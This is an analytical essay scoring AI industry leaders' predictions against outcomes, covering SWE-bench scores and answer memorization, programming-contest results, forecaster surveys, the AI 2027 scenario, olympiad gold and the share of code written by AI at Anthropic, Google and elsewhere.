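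A judge could argue for a somewhat earlier or later date of arrival. Staff at Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. If it was already as good as the final one, the ratio for the one-year version falls to 1.29. A judge might prefer a later date because Anthropic did its own testing and offered the model only to selected partners. Vals AI provides an outside test of many models and gives each the same simple set of tools. By 1 September 2026, ten models from six companies had scored above 90 percent there, and the best, Claude Opus 5, had reached 97 percent. Using that date gives a ratio of 1.8, which is an upper limit because some of the ten had probably passed 90 percent earlier.

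The choice of tools can shift a score by several points. Vals AI measured OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 82.6 percent with its own simple tools and at 76.4 percent with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A claim about "90 percent on SWE-bench" is therefore a little inexact, although no choice of tools would have brought the models of November 2025 to 90 percent.

Amodei was extending a trend, and he said so. He expected an S-curve, in which scores start slowly, rise steeply and then level off, because no model can score more than 100 percent. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic one, where the logarithm of the odds of solving a task rises at a steady rate:

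ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

Here *p* is the share of tasks solved, *t* is time, and *a* and *b* are constants. The left side is −3.48 at 3 percent, 0 at 50 percent and 2.20 at 90 percent. Scores went from 3 to 50 percent in ten months, so the left side rose by about 0.35 a month. At that rate, models would have reached 90 percent in a little over six months and 97 percent in ten. Amodei's guess was therefore more cautious than the curve he was working from. Scores actually took about seventeen months to rise from 50 to 93.9 percent, so the left side rose by an average of 0.16 a month, less than half the earlier rate.

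### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the slowdown. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining tasks were fair. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of those tasks.

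The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a model that fixes the problem correctly but uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that aren't in the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics program, but its tests cover three because the original programmer fixed all three together.

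The faulty tasks were 59.4 percent of the 138, or 82 tasks, which is 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and Amodei's prediction of 90 percent could never have come true. The record at the time was less than three points below that limit.

Six weeks later, Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent. By September, Claude Opus 5 was failing only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found flawed. Either many of those tasks were easier to pass fairly than the engineers thought, or the models had an unfair way of passing them.

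OpenAI had evidence that models had seen some of the benchmark's answers in training, which is possible because the tasks and their solutions are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added such an option in a later version. OpenAI also used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for certain tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same.

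Anthropic also found signs of memorization in Mythos Preview and tried to measure the effect on its scores. It had a Claude model compare every fix with the official one and estimate the probability that it had been copied from memory. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks and recalculated the scores. At its main setting, which removed between 8 and 15 percent of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder version with less leakage of answers, Mythos Preview scored 77.8 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4 percent.

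These checks are good evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at programming than the model before it. They are weaker evidence that it would have scored over 90 percent without memorized answers, because they mainly concern its lead over older models, and Amodei's claim was about the score itself.

He predicted a score, however, and models reached it, so the verdict does not change. The faulty tasks only partly excuse the delay. When his ten-month deadline passed, the best models scored about 75 percent, failing about 125 tasks. Even if those included all 82 faulty tasks, the models also failed more than 40 in which the engineers had not found faults.

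### The world's best competitive programmer

Programming contests largely avoid the issue of memorized answers because the organisers write new problems for each one. The contests also rank AI systems directly against people, which makes it tempting to predict when an AI system will come first.

On 3 February 2025, Altman told students in Tokyo that OpenAI's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before answering, had ranked around one millionth among the world's competitive programmers. He said that a later model had reached the top 10,000, that o3 was 175th, and that an internal model was now around 50th. He added that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year" (University of Tokyo, *UTokyo hosts OpenAI’s Sam Altman for talk event with students*, 2025).

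Weil made a similar claim on a podcast that spring. He thought AI would become better than people in 2025, "at least by the competitive coding benchmark" (Outlook Business, *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil*, 2025). The headline left out that qualification, which turned a claim about contests into one about human coders in general. Weil's claim was broader than Altman's in one respect, since any company's AI could fulfil it.

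Neither man named a contest. Four results bear on their claims.

| Contest | When | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, heuristic division | July 2025 | 12 finalists | OpenAI's model came second |
| ICPC World Finals | September 2025 | University teams | OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | December 2025 | 804 participants | Sakana AI's agent came first |
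| AtCoder World Tour Finals, algorithm division | 2026 | Invited finalists | OpenAI's model came first |

The World Tour Finals, held in Tokyo by the contest company AtCoder, have two divisions. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, programmers in the heuristic division look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem, while those in the algorithm division need an efficient way to compute an exact answer to a hard mathematical one.

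In the 2025 heuristic final, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's model after ten hours of continuous work. Dębiak had previously worked for OpenAI, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The model took an early lead but lost it midway, and Dębiak finished about 9.5 percent ahead, based on the scores in Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model came second, ahead of the other eleven finalists.

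At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), however, OpenAI's system beat every human team. Teams of three students from the same university have five hours to solve twelve problems. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, and the best human team solved eleven. If this contest counts, Altman's claim came true in about seven of the eleven months he allowed, for a slip ratio of around 0.65. But only students can enter, and many of the world's best competitive programmers left university years ago, so beating every team doesn't necessarily make an AI number one in the world.

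In December, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests with about $1,300 of computing power. The agent used several companies' frontier models, so its win supports Weil's claim about AI in general but not Altman's claim about OpenAI. The contest was open to anyone, so the win is weaker evidence than a win in the World Tour Finals would have been.

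OpenAI's clearest victory came about a year after Dębiak's, in AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final. AtCoder offered an additional "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and finished first (*World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, 2026), but nobody won it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's model solved all five problems without internet access and scored the maximum 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, and there were two problems that no human solved.

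Judged by this contest, Altman's claim came true about seventeen months after he made it, and the ratio is roughly 1.6. A remark reported by The Decoder supports the later date. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said during the contest that the company's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. That was around the turn of the year, when Altman's deadline fell.

Altman's claim was "late" if "number one" strictly means that no human competitor is better, but "early" on the charitable reading that first place in any major international contest is enough. These verdicts are further apart than those for Amodei's claim about SWE-bench, because a benchmark has one list of tasks while competitive programming has many contests, each with its own rules and entrants. Altman himself used an internal ranking, which outsiders could not check. He also qualified his claim with "maybe",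 which deserves some allowance.

Altman was more cautious that day about coding agents, saying that a lot of research remained before OpenAI would have one. Later the same month, Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that programmers could give whole tasks to. Altman's remark can't be scored, because it had no deadline and concerned his own company, but it would be hard to call it hype. He also told the students that reasoning models were reaching benchmark scores that OpenAI would once have expected only from GPT-6, a model two generations ahead, so OpenAI's earlier expectations had evidently been too low.

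### How outsiders did on the same benchmarks

If executives overshoot because they have something to sell, people without that incentive should do better on the same questions. A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, allows this comparison. Around the end of 2024, 421 respondents forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

The survey's respondents were not representative of the public. Most learned of the survey from the AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter, according to an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. About 73 percent reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction above 10 percent. The respondents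 were about as confident in rapid progress as the executives, but few stood to gain from a bold forecast.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
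| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the forecasters expected too much. (Some answered before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best known scores on SWE-bench from 55 to 71.7 percent and on FrontierMath from 2 to 24.)

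The survey's respondents gave reasons similar to Amodei's for their high forecasts. Some said that companies train hard for this particular benchmark, and others that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI considered these arguments broadly correct and found it "slightly puzzling" that scores didn't end up closer to 90. It doubted that faulty tasks explained the shortfall, because it estimated an error rate of only 5 to 10 percent. OpenAI's audit later implied a much higher rate.

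Amodei had a company to promote, but on this benchmark he was no more wrong than the hundreds of outsiders in the survey. He predicted 90 percent when the best score was about 50, and models made three quarters of that rise. The survey forecasters predicted 88 percent, and their task was easier because many of them knew that o3 had scored 71.7 percent. Models made only a little over half of the rise from o3's score to the survey's prediction.

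Shared enthusiasm for AI may not explain why both groups' forecasts were too high. Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well overall as those who expected them later. Epoch AI found a small advantage for the later group that could easily have been chance.

The survey's forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The three companies' revenue, measured as one month's sales times twelve, was nearly double the median forecast. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the true figure, at the high end of the growth many respondents assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who finished third of the 421, also forecast too low, at about $17 billion. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had "completely bombed" on revenue and had been somewhat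 too optimistic about benchmarks.

This is the opposite of what one would expect from Brooks's account of slow adoption. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, since a few heavy users can account for much of it, but in 2025 customers were buying AI faster than even enthusiasts had expected.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65 percent for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent every time, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents' forecasting skill. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so nobody could score it.

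### The self-graded scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, was bolder than the survey. It described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. In early 2026, the group checked the parts that had come due and published the results in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

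They concluded that the quantities they had forecast were moving at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, if steady, a forecast result would take 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.54, times as long to arrive as predicted. This slip ratio falls between the 1.40 and 1.68 for the two versions of Amodei's SWE-bench claim.

One of AI 2027's worst misses was on SWE-bench. It predicted that the top score would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. Some of its other forecasts were more accurate. It predicted annualized revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The length of programming task that AI could handle was growing at 1.04 times the pace in AI 2027's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in its published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

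The overall figure depends a good deal on how AI Futures Project combined the forecasts. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, and to keep these from dominating, the group averaged within each category and then across categories. Counting every forecast equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The group chose the method that made it look worse, which is reassuring in a self-assessment. During 2025, it also moved its expected dates for powerful AI further into the future.

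### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

People less enthusiastic about AI made the opposite mistake. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's leading mathematics contest for school students, competitors try to solve six problems over two days, and roughly the top twelfth win gold medals. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had scored high enough for gold. Each system solved all but the last problem.

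In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts on AI and other risks and for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. It asked them how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

On the logarithmic score, the result was a surprise of 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. If Amodei meant 70 percent when he said "probably" about SWE-bench, missing his deadline would be a surprise of 1.7 bits. Because one contest could be a fluke, the tournament's three other questions about AI are also relevant. They covered benchmark scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what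 happened, and the experts 24.6 percent.

The superforecasters were predicting three years ahead, before ChatGPT came out, while Amodei was predicting one year ahead with a steep trend already visible. The comparison therefore cannot establish that he is the better forecaster, but it does count against the idea that bad forecasts about AI come mainly from people with a commercial interest in them. The superforecasters, who had no AI company to promote and an excellent record on other subjects, were further off than he was.

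Whether people's predictions about test scores and contests were too high or too low had more to do with their existing beliefs about AI, and with the test they were asked about, than with who employed them. Amodei, the survey's respondents and *AI 2027* all predicted too much progress on SWE-bench, but the same respondents predicted too little on Cybench and OSWorld.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that by December 2026 AI would probably be able to solve the hardest problem at that year's olympiad. She thought it probably still couldn't write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish, and she expected about four in five of the limits she predicted to hold. Before the end of the year, AI systems had proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for generations.

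## The share of code written by AI

Unlike a model's score on a fixed set of programming tasks, the share of code written by AI depends on how many people use AI and what they use it for, as well as on the models and their tools. Predictions about this share therefore test how well company leaders understand adoption as well as the technology. The best-known is Amodei's claim on 10 March 2025 that AI would soon be writing 90 percent of code.

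### What Amodei predicted

Amodei made the claim at the Council on Foreign Relations, after the presider asked whether AI would help people do more or leave them on the sofa collecting a basic income. He turned to programming, where he thought AI was making the most progress. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months," referring to a world in which AI writes 90 percent of the code. He added, more tentatively, that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it.

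He then said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, make the main design decisions, fit new code to code others had written, and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they had to do these tasks. He thought AI would eventually take over these remaining "little islands" but gave no date.

News coverage left out much of this. Fortune (2025) wrote that the prediction "could kill thousands of jobs", and one of its photo captions replaced Amodei's "may" with "will". After the six months, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* described the claim as AI writing 90 percent of the code that developers used to write. That is a harder test than 90 percent of all code, because AI can also raise its share of all code by writing code that nobody would have written before.

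Amodei did not say whose code he meant. A strict reading covers all code written anywhere. But he introduced the claim with "what we are finding", which suggests that he was generalizing from his own company, so a charitable reading covers only Anthropic's code.

He also did not say which code counts. Suppose that in one day an engineer writes 100 lines by hand and merges them, which means they pass review and enter the team's shared code. The same day, her AI agent writes 1,000 lines. She throws away 600, runs 300 once to analyse an experiment, and merges the last 100. AI has written 91 percent of the lines generated, 80 percent of the lines used, and 50 percent of the lines merged. People who talk about a programmer's output usually mean merged code, so the strict reading here counts only merged code.

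### How close Anthropic came

Until Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, its models wrote a share of its merged code "in the low single digits", according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Amodei was therefore predicting a rise from a few percent to 90 percent by September.

In September, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90 percent" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought he had been wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". In October, he told Marc Benioff at a Salesforce conference that some people thought the prediction had failed, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was the case "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

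The press mostly reported the first half of this exchange. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* left the qualification out of its headline and changed "many teams" to "most teams" in the article.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the claim that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He concluded that AI was writing about 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but something like 50 percent across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if he counted all useful code, including single-use scripts. His figures are estimates based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He expected the company to reach 90 percent, on a reasonable definition, 9 to 15 months after the prediction.

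Greenblatt also scored the forecast, taking "three to six months" to imply about a 65 percent chance of success within six months. On that assumption, the miss gives Amodei a Brier score of 0.42 and a surprise of 1.5 bits. Greenblatt had expected a miss, and he guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. He was less worried about the size of the error than about Amodei's failure to admit it clearly. He asked Anthropic to publish the share in an official document and explain its method of measurement.

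Three more figures came out in January 2026, and they differ. On 14 January, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported that Claude was generating more than 90 percent of the software behind its own new versions. Later that month, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that he had not written any code for over two months and that "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic came from AI. But *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a company spokesperson put the company-wide figure between 70 and 90 percent.

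Later evidence supports the spokesperson. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines that Anthropic merged into production code. If the January figure of over 90 percent had measured the same thing, Claude's share would have fallen while its models were getting much better. Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more included scripts and experimental code. It also calls the 80 percent figure conservative, because its system misses some of Claude's lines and other programs, not people, generated some of the rest.

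The first official company-wide figure of 90 percent came in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares, which states that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing also does not state how much of Claude's code reaches users without human corrections. It therefore provides the official figure Greenblatt had asked for, but without the precision.

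| Date | Share written by AI | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged lines |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90 percent" | Not specified |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines, Greenblatt's estimate |
| 14 January 2026 | Over 90% | Software behind new versions of Claude |
| 29 January 2026 | 70 to 90% | The whole company, according to a spokesperson |
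| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into production code |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Code "contributions" |

The verdict for Anthropic is "late", but how late depends on which of these figures one accepts. The deadline was 10 September 2025, 184 days after the claim. By the 14 January figure, the prediction took 310 days to come true, a slip of about four months and a slip ratio of 1.7. By the filing, it took about eighteen months, a slip of about a year and a ratio of about 3. Both ratios use the later end of Amodei's range, and using the earlier end, three months, would double them. Someone who counts every useful script could argue that he was on time or only slightly late, but nobody has published a measurement that counts code this way.

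Greenblatt's range of 9 to 15 months includes the January date but not September 2026. By the stricter count, even Greenblatt, a sceptic who had looked closely at the evidence, expected AI's share of code to reach 90 percent too early.

As with SWE-bench, progress slowed above 50 percent. Claude's share of merged code rose from perhaps 3 percent to about 50 percent in seven months. On a steady S-curve, it would have reached 90 percent in February 2026, but in May it was still only somewhere above 80 percent. The last parts of a job may be the hardest to hand over to AI. Amodei had listed several such parts, but he did not expect them to delay the rise to 90 percent.

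The twelve months in his prediction ended on 10 March 2026. AI was then probably writing between 70 and 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, which is less than "essentially all". Strictly, the prediction was not met, but he said only that this "may" happen, which should count heavily in his favor.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Figures published by other large companies are the best available check on whether Anthropic is unusual. By October 2024, AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), an economic study of AI coding. By April 2026, the figure was 75 percent, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after merging.

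Google's share went from about 25 to 75 percent in eighteen months. If it follows an S-curve, going from 75 to 90 percent will take half as long as going from 25 to 75, so Google would reach 90 percent around January 2027. That would be 22 months after Amodei's claim, a slip ratio of about 3.7, at a company that builds frontier models and employs top engineers. This estimate relies on two data points, and Google may have changed how it counts between them.

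Microsoft's figure is older and vaguer. In April 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Zuckerberg on stage that software had probably written "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today". Repos, or repositories, are where a company stores its code. Google's figure covers new code, but Nadella's, taken literally, covers all of Microsoft's code, including decades of old work. If a company adds 20 percent to its code in a year and AI writes half of the addition, AI will have written a little over 8 percent of the total. It would have been extraordinary for AI to have written 30 percent of all Microsoft's code by early 2025, so Nadella probably meant new code. Headlines gave only the top of his range, "as much as 30%", and Nolan was still using that figure nine months later.

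Zuckerberg said that month that he expected AI to do half of Meta's development within a year. He also guessed that within 12 to 18 months it would write most of the code for the company's work on Llama, its family of language models. The first prediction was partly a target. Mashable's headline, which *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* also cites, was that he "wants" AI to do half of Meta's coding by 2026.

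Google's figures make both of Zuckerberg's predictions look reasonable. The share of its code written by AI passed 50 percent at some point between October 2024 and April 2026, and he allowed until April 2026 for the first prediction and October 2026 for the second. But judging them requires a count of Meta's own code, broken down by project for the Llama prediction. His predictions were also easier to meet than Amodei's. On an S-curve that starts at 3 percent, reaching 50 percent takes about three fifths of the time needed to reach 90 percent, and Zuckerberg allowed at least twice as long as Amodei did.

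### The rest of the industry

Researchers can't see most of the code that companies write, so they study public projects, where anyone can read each change. They usually look for explicit traces of AI, such as a note that names an AI system as co-author. The share they find depends heavily on which projects they choose and which traces they count as evidence of AI.

The lowest figures come from the software that other software relies on most. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 589,798 commits, or saved changes, in 5,682 repositories of this kind of software. The share of commits that declared AI involvement rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. A narrower analysis, which covered fifteen large projects and accepted fewer kinds of evidence of AI use, found a share below one percent for the first half of 2026.

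*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted lines of code, which makes it more relevant to Amodei's claim. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others review before merging. Those with traces of AI made up 11.1 percent of merged lines across 1,009 repositories in the first quarter of 2026, and 20.6 percent (plus or minus about three points) across 1,152 repositories in the second. The most recent count, with data up to 1 December 2026, is by Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents. It sampled 1,990 of the newest public pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found signs of an agent in 17.8 percent.

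Other studies estimate how much code AI wrote, whether or not anyone declared it. A study in *Science* estimated that AI wrote 29 to 30 percent of the Python functions, or small blocks of code, that American contributors added to GitHub at the end of 2024. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites a ShiftMag figure of 26.9 percent of production code, based on 4.2 million developers between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure is second-hand but consistent with the others. Developers surveyed about code that AI generated "or assisted" report more than 40 percent.

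| Measure | Period | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to 5,682 critical repositories, declared use only | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| New public pull requests, visible agents only | To December 2026 | 17.8% |
| Merged lines in 1,152 public repositories, traceable use only | April to June 2026 | 20.6% |
| Production code of 4.2 million developers | November 2025 to February 2026 | 26.9% |
| Python functions by American contributors | End of 2024 | 29 to 30% |

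The first three figures are minimums, because many people use AI without leaving a trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, concluded that "silent agents" accounted for most of the projects with agents. AI could have written 90 percent of merged lines in the second quarter of 2026 only if fewer than one in four AI-written lines left a trace, which is possible.

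The companies' own figures are a better reason to doubt it. In spring 2026, Google reported that AI wrote 75 percent of its code, and Anthropic reported a little over 80 percent. Both make coding tools, encourage their staff to use them and pay less for them than anyone else, so the average bank or hospital is unlikely to have been ahead of them. On the strict reading, the industry-wide verdict is "not reached". Nearly 21 months had passed since the prediction by early December 2026, so the slip ratio is at least 3.4.

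A looser count could give a different answer. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), John Gruber of the blog Daring Fireball revisited the prediction after a year. He had expected to laugh at it, but concluded that AI might well be generating 90 percent or more of the lines of code written that day, because people were using it to make programs that would not otherwise exist.

He gave no data, but he could have been close, judging by figures from GitHub. The site recorded about a billion commits in all of 2025, according to Anthropic, and by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. If people kept making commits at the 2025 rate and AI accounts for the whole increase, AI made at least 13 of every 14 commits, or 93 percent. Those are big assumptions, and commits are a rough measure of code. A commit may contain one line or ten thousand, some agents save their work after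 every instruction, and many of these projects are probably experiments that nobody will use. A judge willing to count all the commits could mark the claim "late" rather than "not reached".

In January 2026, Cherny wrote that most of the industry would see figures like Anthropic's "in the coming months", though some companies would take longer than others. Public data show little sign that most companies have reached similar levels, but he set no specific deadline for judging the prediction.

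### Why 90 percent of the code is much less than 90 percent of the work

AI can reach a share of 90 percent without anyone writing less. If people write *H* lines and AI's share of the total is *s*, AI must be writing

*H* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) lines.

When AI writes 50 percent of the code, it writes one line for each line people write. At 80 percent it writes four, at 90 percent nine, and at 99 percent ninety-nine. If people at a company keep writing as much code as they did before AI, its share reaches 90 percent once the company's total output has grown tenfold.

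Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, the remaining 20 percent was 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. That 20 percent includes some code that Claude or other programs wrote but the company's system didn't recognize as theirs, so the amount that people typed may well have fallen. But the figures don't show a drop anywhere near 90 percent.

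The multiples are hard to interpret. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the filing puts average daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level, which is over five times the figure for the previous quarter. Agents may have become much more productive over the summer, or the two figures may measure different things. The earlier one describes a typical engineer's merged code, while the later one is an average of contributed code, which a few very heavy users can raise. Anthropic said that even eightfold was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

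More lines do not make a company proportionately more productive, because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. The limit is known as Amdahl's law. If an engineer spends a fraction *w* of her time writing code and AI makes that part *k* times faster, her work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *w*) + *w* ÷ *k*).

If an engineer spends 40 percent of her time writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster, she works 1.56 times as fast overall. Even if AI made the writing instantaneous, she would work at most 1.67 times as fast, because meetings, design and review would take as long as before. Review may even take longer, since Anthropic reports that checking code has become a bottleneck as its engineers produce more of it.

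Greenblatt guessed that AI writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code would make its engineers less than twice as productive. He argued that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, and that employees at an AI company may use AI more than is efficient, to learn how it works or to test their own product. A reader objected that good companies hold engineers responsible for the quality of the code they merge, so the extra code should be valuable, and said they would have been surprised by less than a fourfold gain.

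Later evidence from Anthropic is closer to the reader's number. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent thought Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat smaller, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Under Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain is possible only if AI speeds up more than three quarters of a person's work. Claude could have sped up that much, since by then it was also running experiments and tracking down faults.

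Outside the leading companies, the gap between AI's share of code and the increase in output was once much larger. In the Science study, developers who adopted AI made only 3.6 percent more contributions per quarter, when AI was writing almost a third of Python functions in the United States. Those tools were far weaker than today's agents, so the result is a poor guide to 2026, but it shows that AI can write a large share of code while output rises very little.

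Even a real gain in productivity need not reduce the number of programmers. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and nobody lost a job as a result. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make the fixes, so without Claude the company would probably have left the errors unfixed.

Amodei made the same argument in his conversation with Benioff. If Claude writes 90 percent of the code, he said, "you need just as many software engineers", because they move to review, supervision and the hardest problems. He had not predicted mass redundancies for 2025, so his prediction should not be judged by whether they happened. Many people who heard it expected them, however, and took their absence as proof that he was wrong. Nolan reports that openings for entry-level software engineers have declined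 as AI has written more code, but cautions that other factors have also contributed.

### Claims about replacing programmers

Some executives have made predictions about AI doing software engineers' jobs. In January 2025, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would have an AI that year capable of working as a mid-level engineer.

The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, whose models were among the strongest at programming. Anthropic says its beginning engineers carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced engineers receive a goal and work out how to reach it, and the most senior decide which goals are worth pursuing. A mid-level engineer is in the middle group. In November 2025, Claude succeeded at about 26 percent of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, and many employees thought its code was still worse than a person's.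 By May 2026, the success rate was 76 percent and employees considered the code about as good as their own.

By this evidence, Zuckerberg's claim was not true at the end of 2025 but was at least arguable five months later. The verdict is "late", with a slip ratio of about 1.4. The figures are less reliable because another copy of Claude judged whether each task had succeeded. Failing a quarter of tasks might also be too often for a mid-level engineer, though few engineers are given such varied work. A more generous reader could say that AI was already doing much of a mid-level engineer's routine work in 2025.

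Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, is not a frontier AI executive in the sense used here, but his 2024 remark that most developers might not be coding in 24 months is widely quoted. That put the deadline in 2026. Cherny and some of his colleagues have stopped coding, and Anthropic's filing describes engineers who increasingly "direct and review". Elsewhere, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* followed 337 regular contributors to public projects and detected AI use by 202 of them (60 percent), but using AI for some changes falls far short of giving up coding. The verdict is "not reached" if we ignore the "might", though with it Garman claimed only that this was possible.

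It is too early to judge the boldest prediction. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That includes work that he said in March 2025 would still need people, such as design decisions and judgements about security.

The earlier end of his range passed in July 2026, when people were still directing and reviewing the work even at Anthropic. The later end is January 2027. Anthropic has since begun testing Claude Ship, a service whose agents fix, review and approve changes to code. According to ITPro, the company warns that the service may miss bugs. The prediction could come true on a charitable reading, which requires only that the best models be able to do most of an engineer's work by the deadline, whether or not employers let them. If it means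 that most of the industry must be working this way, the figures for public code make that very unlikely by January.

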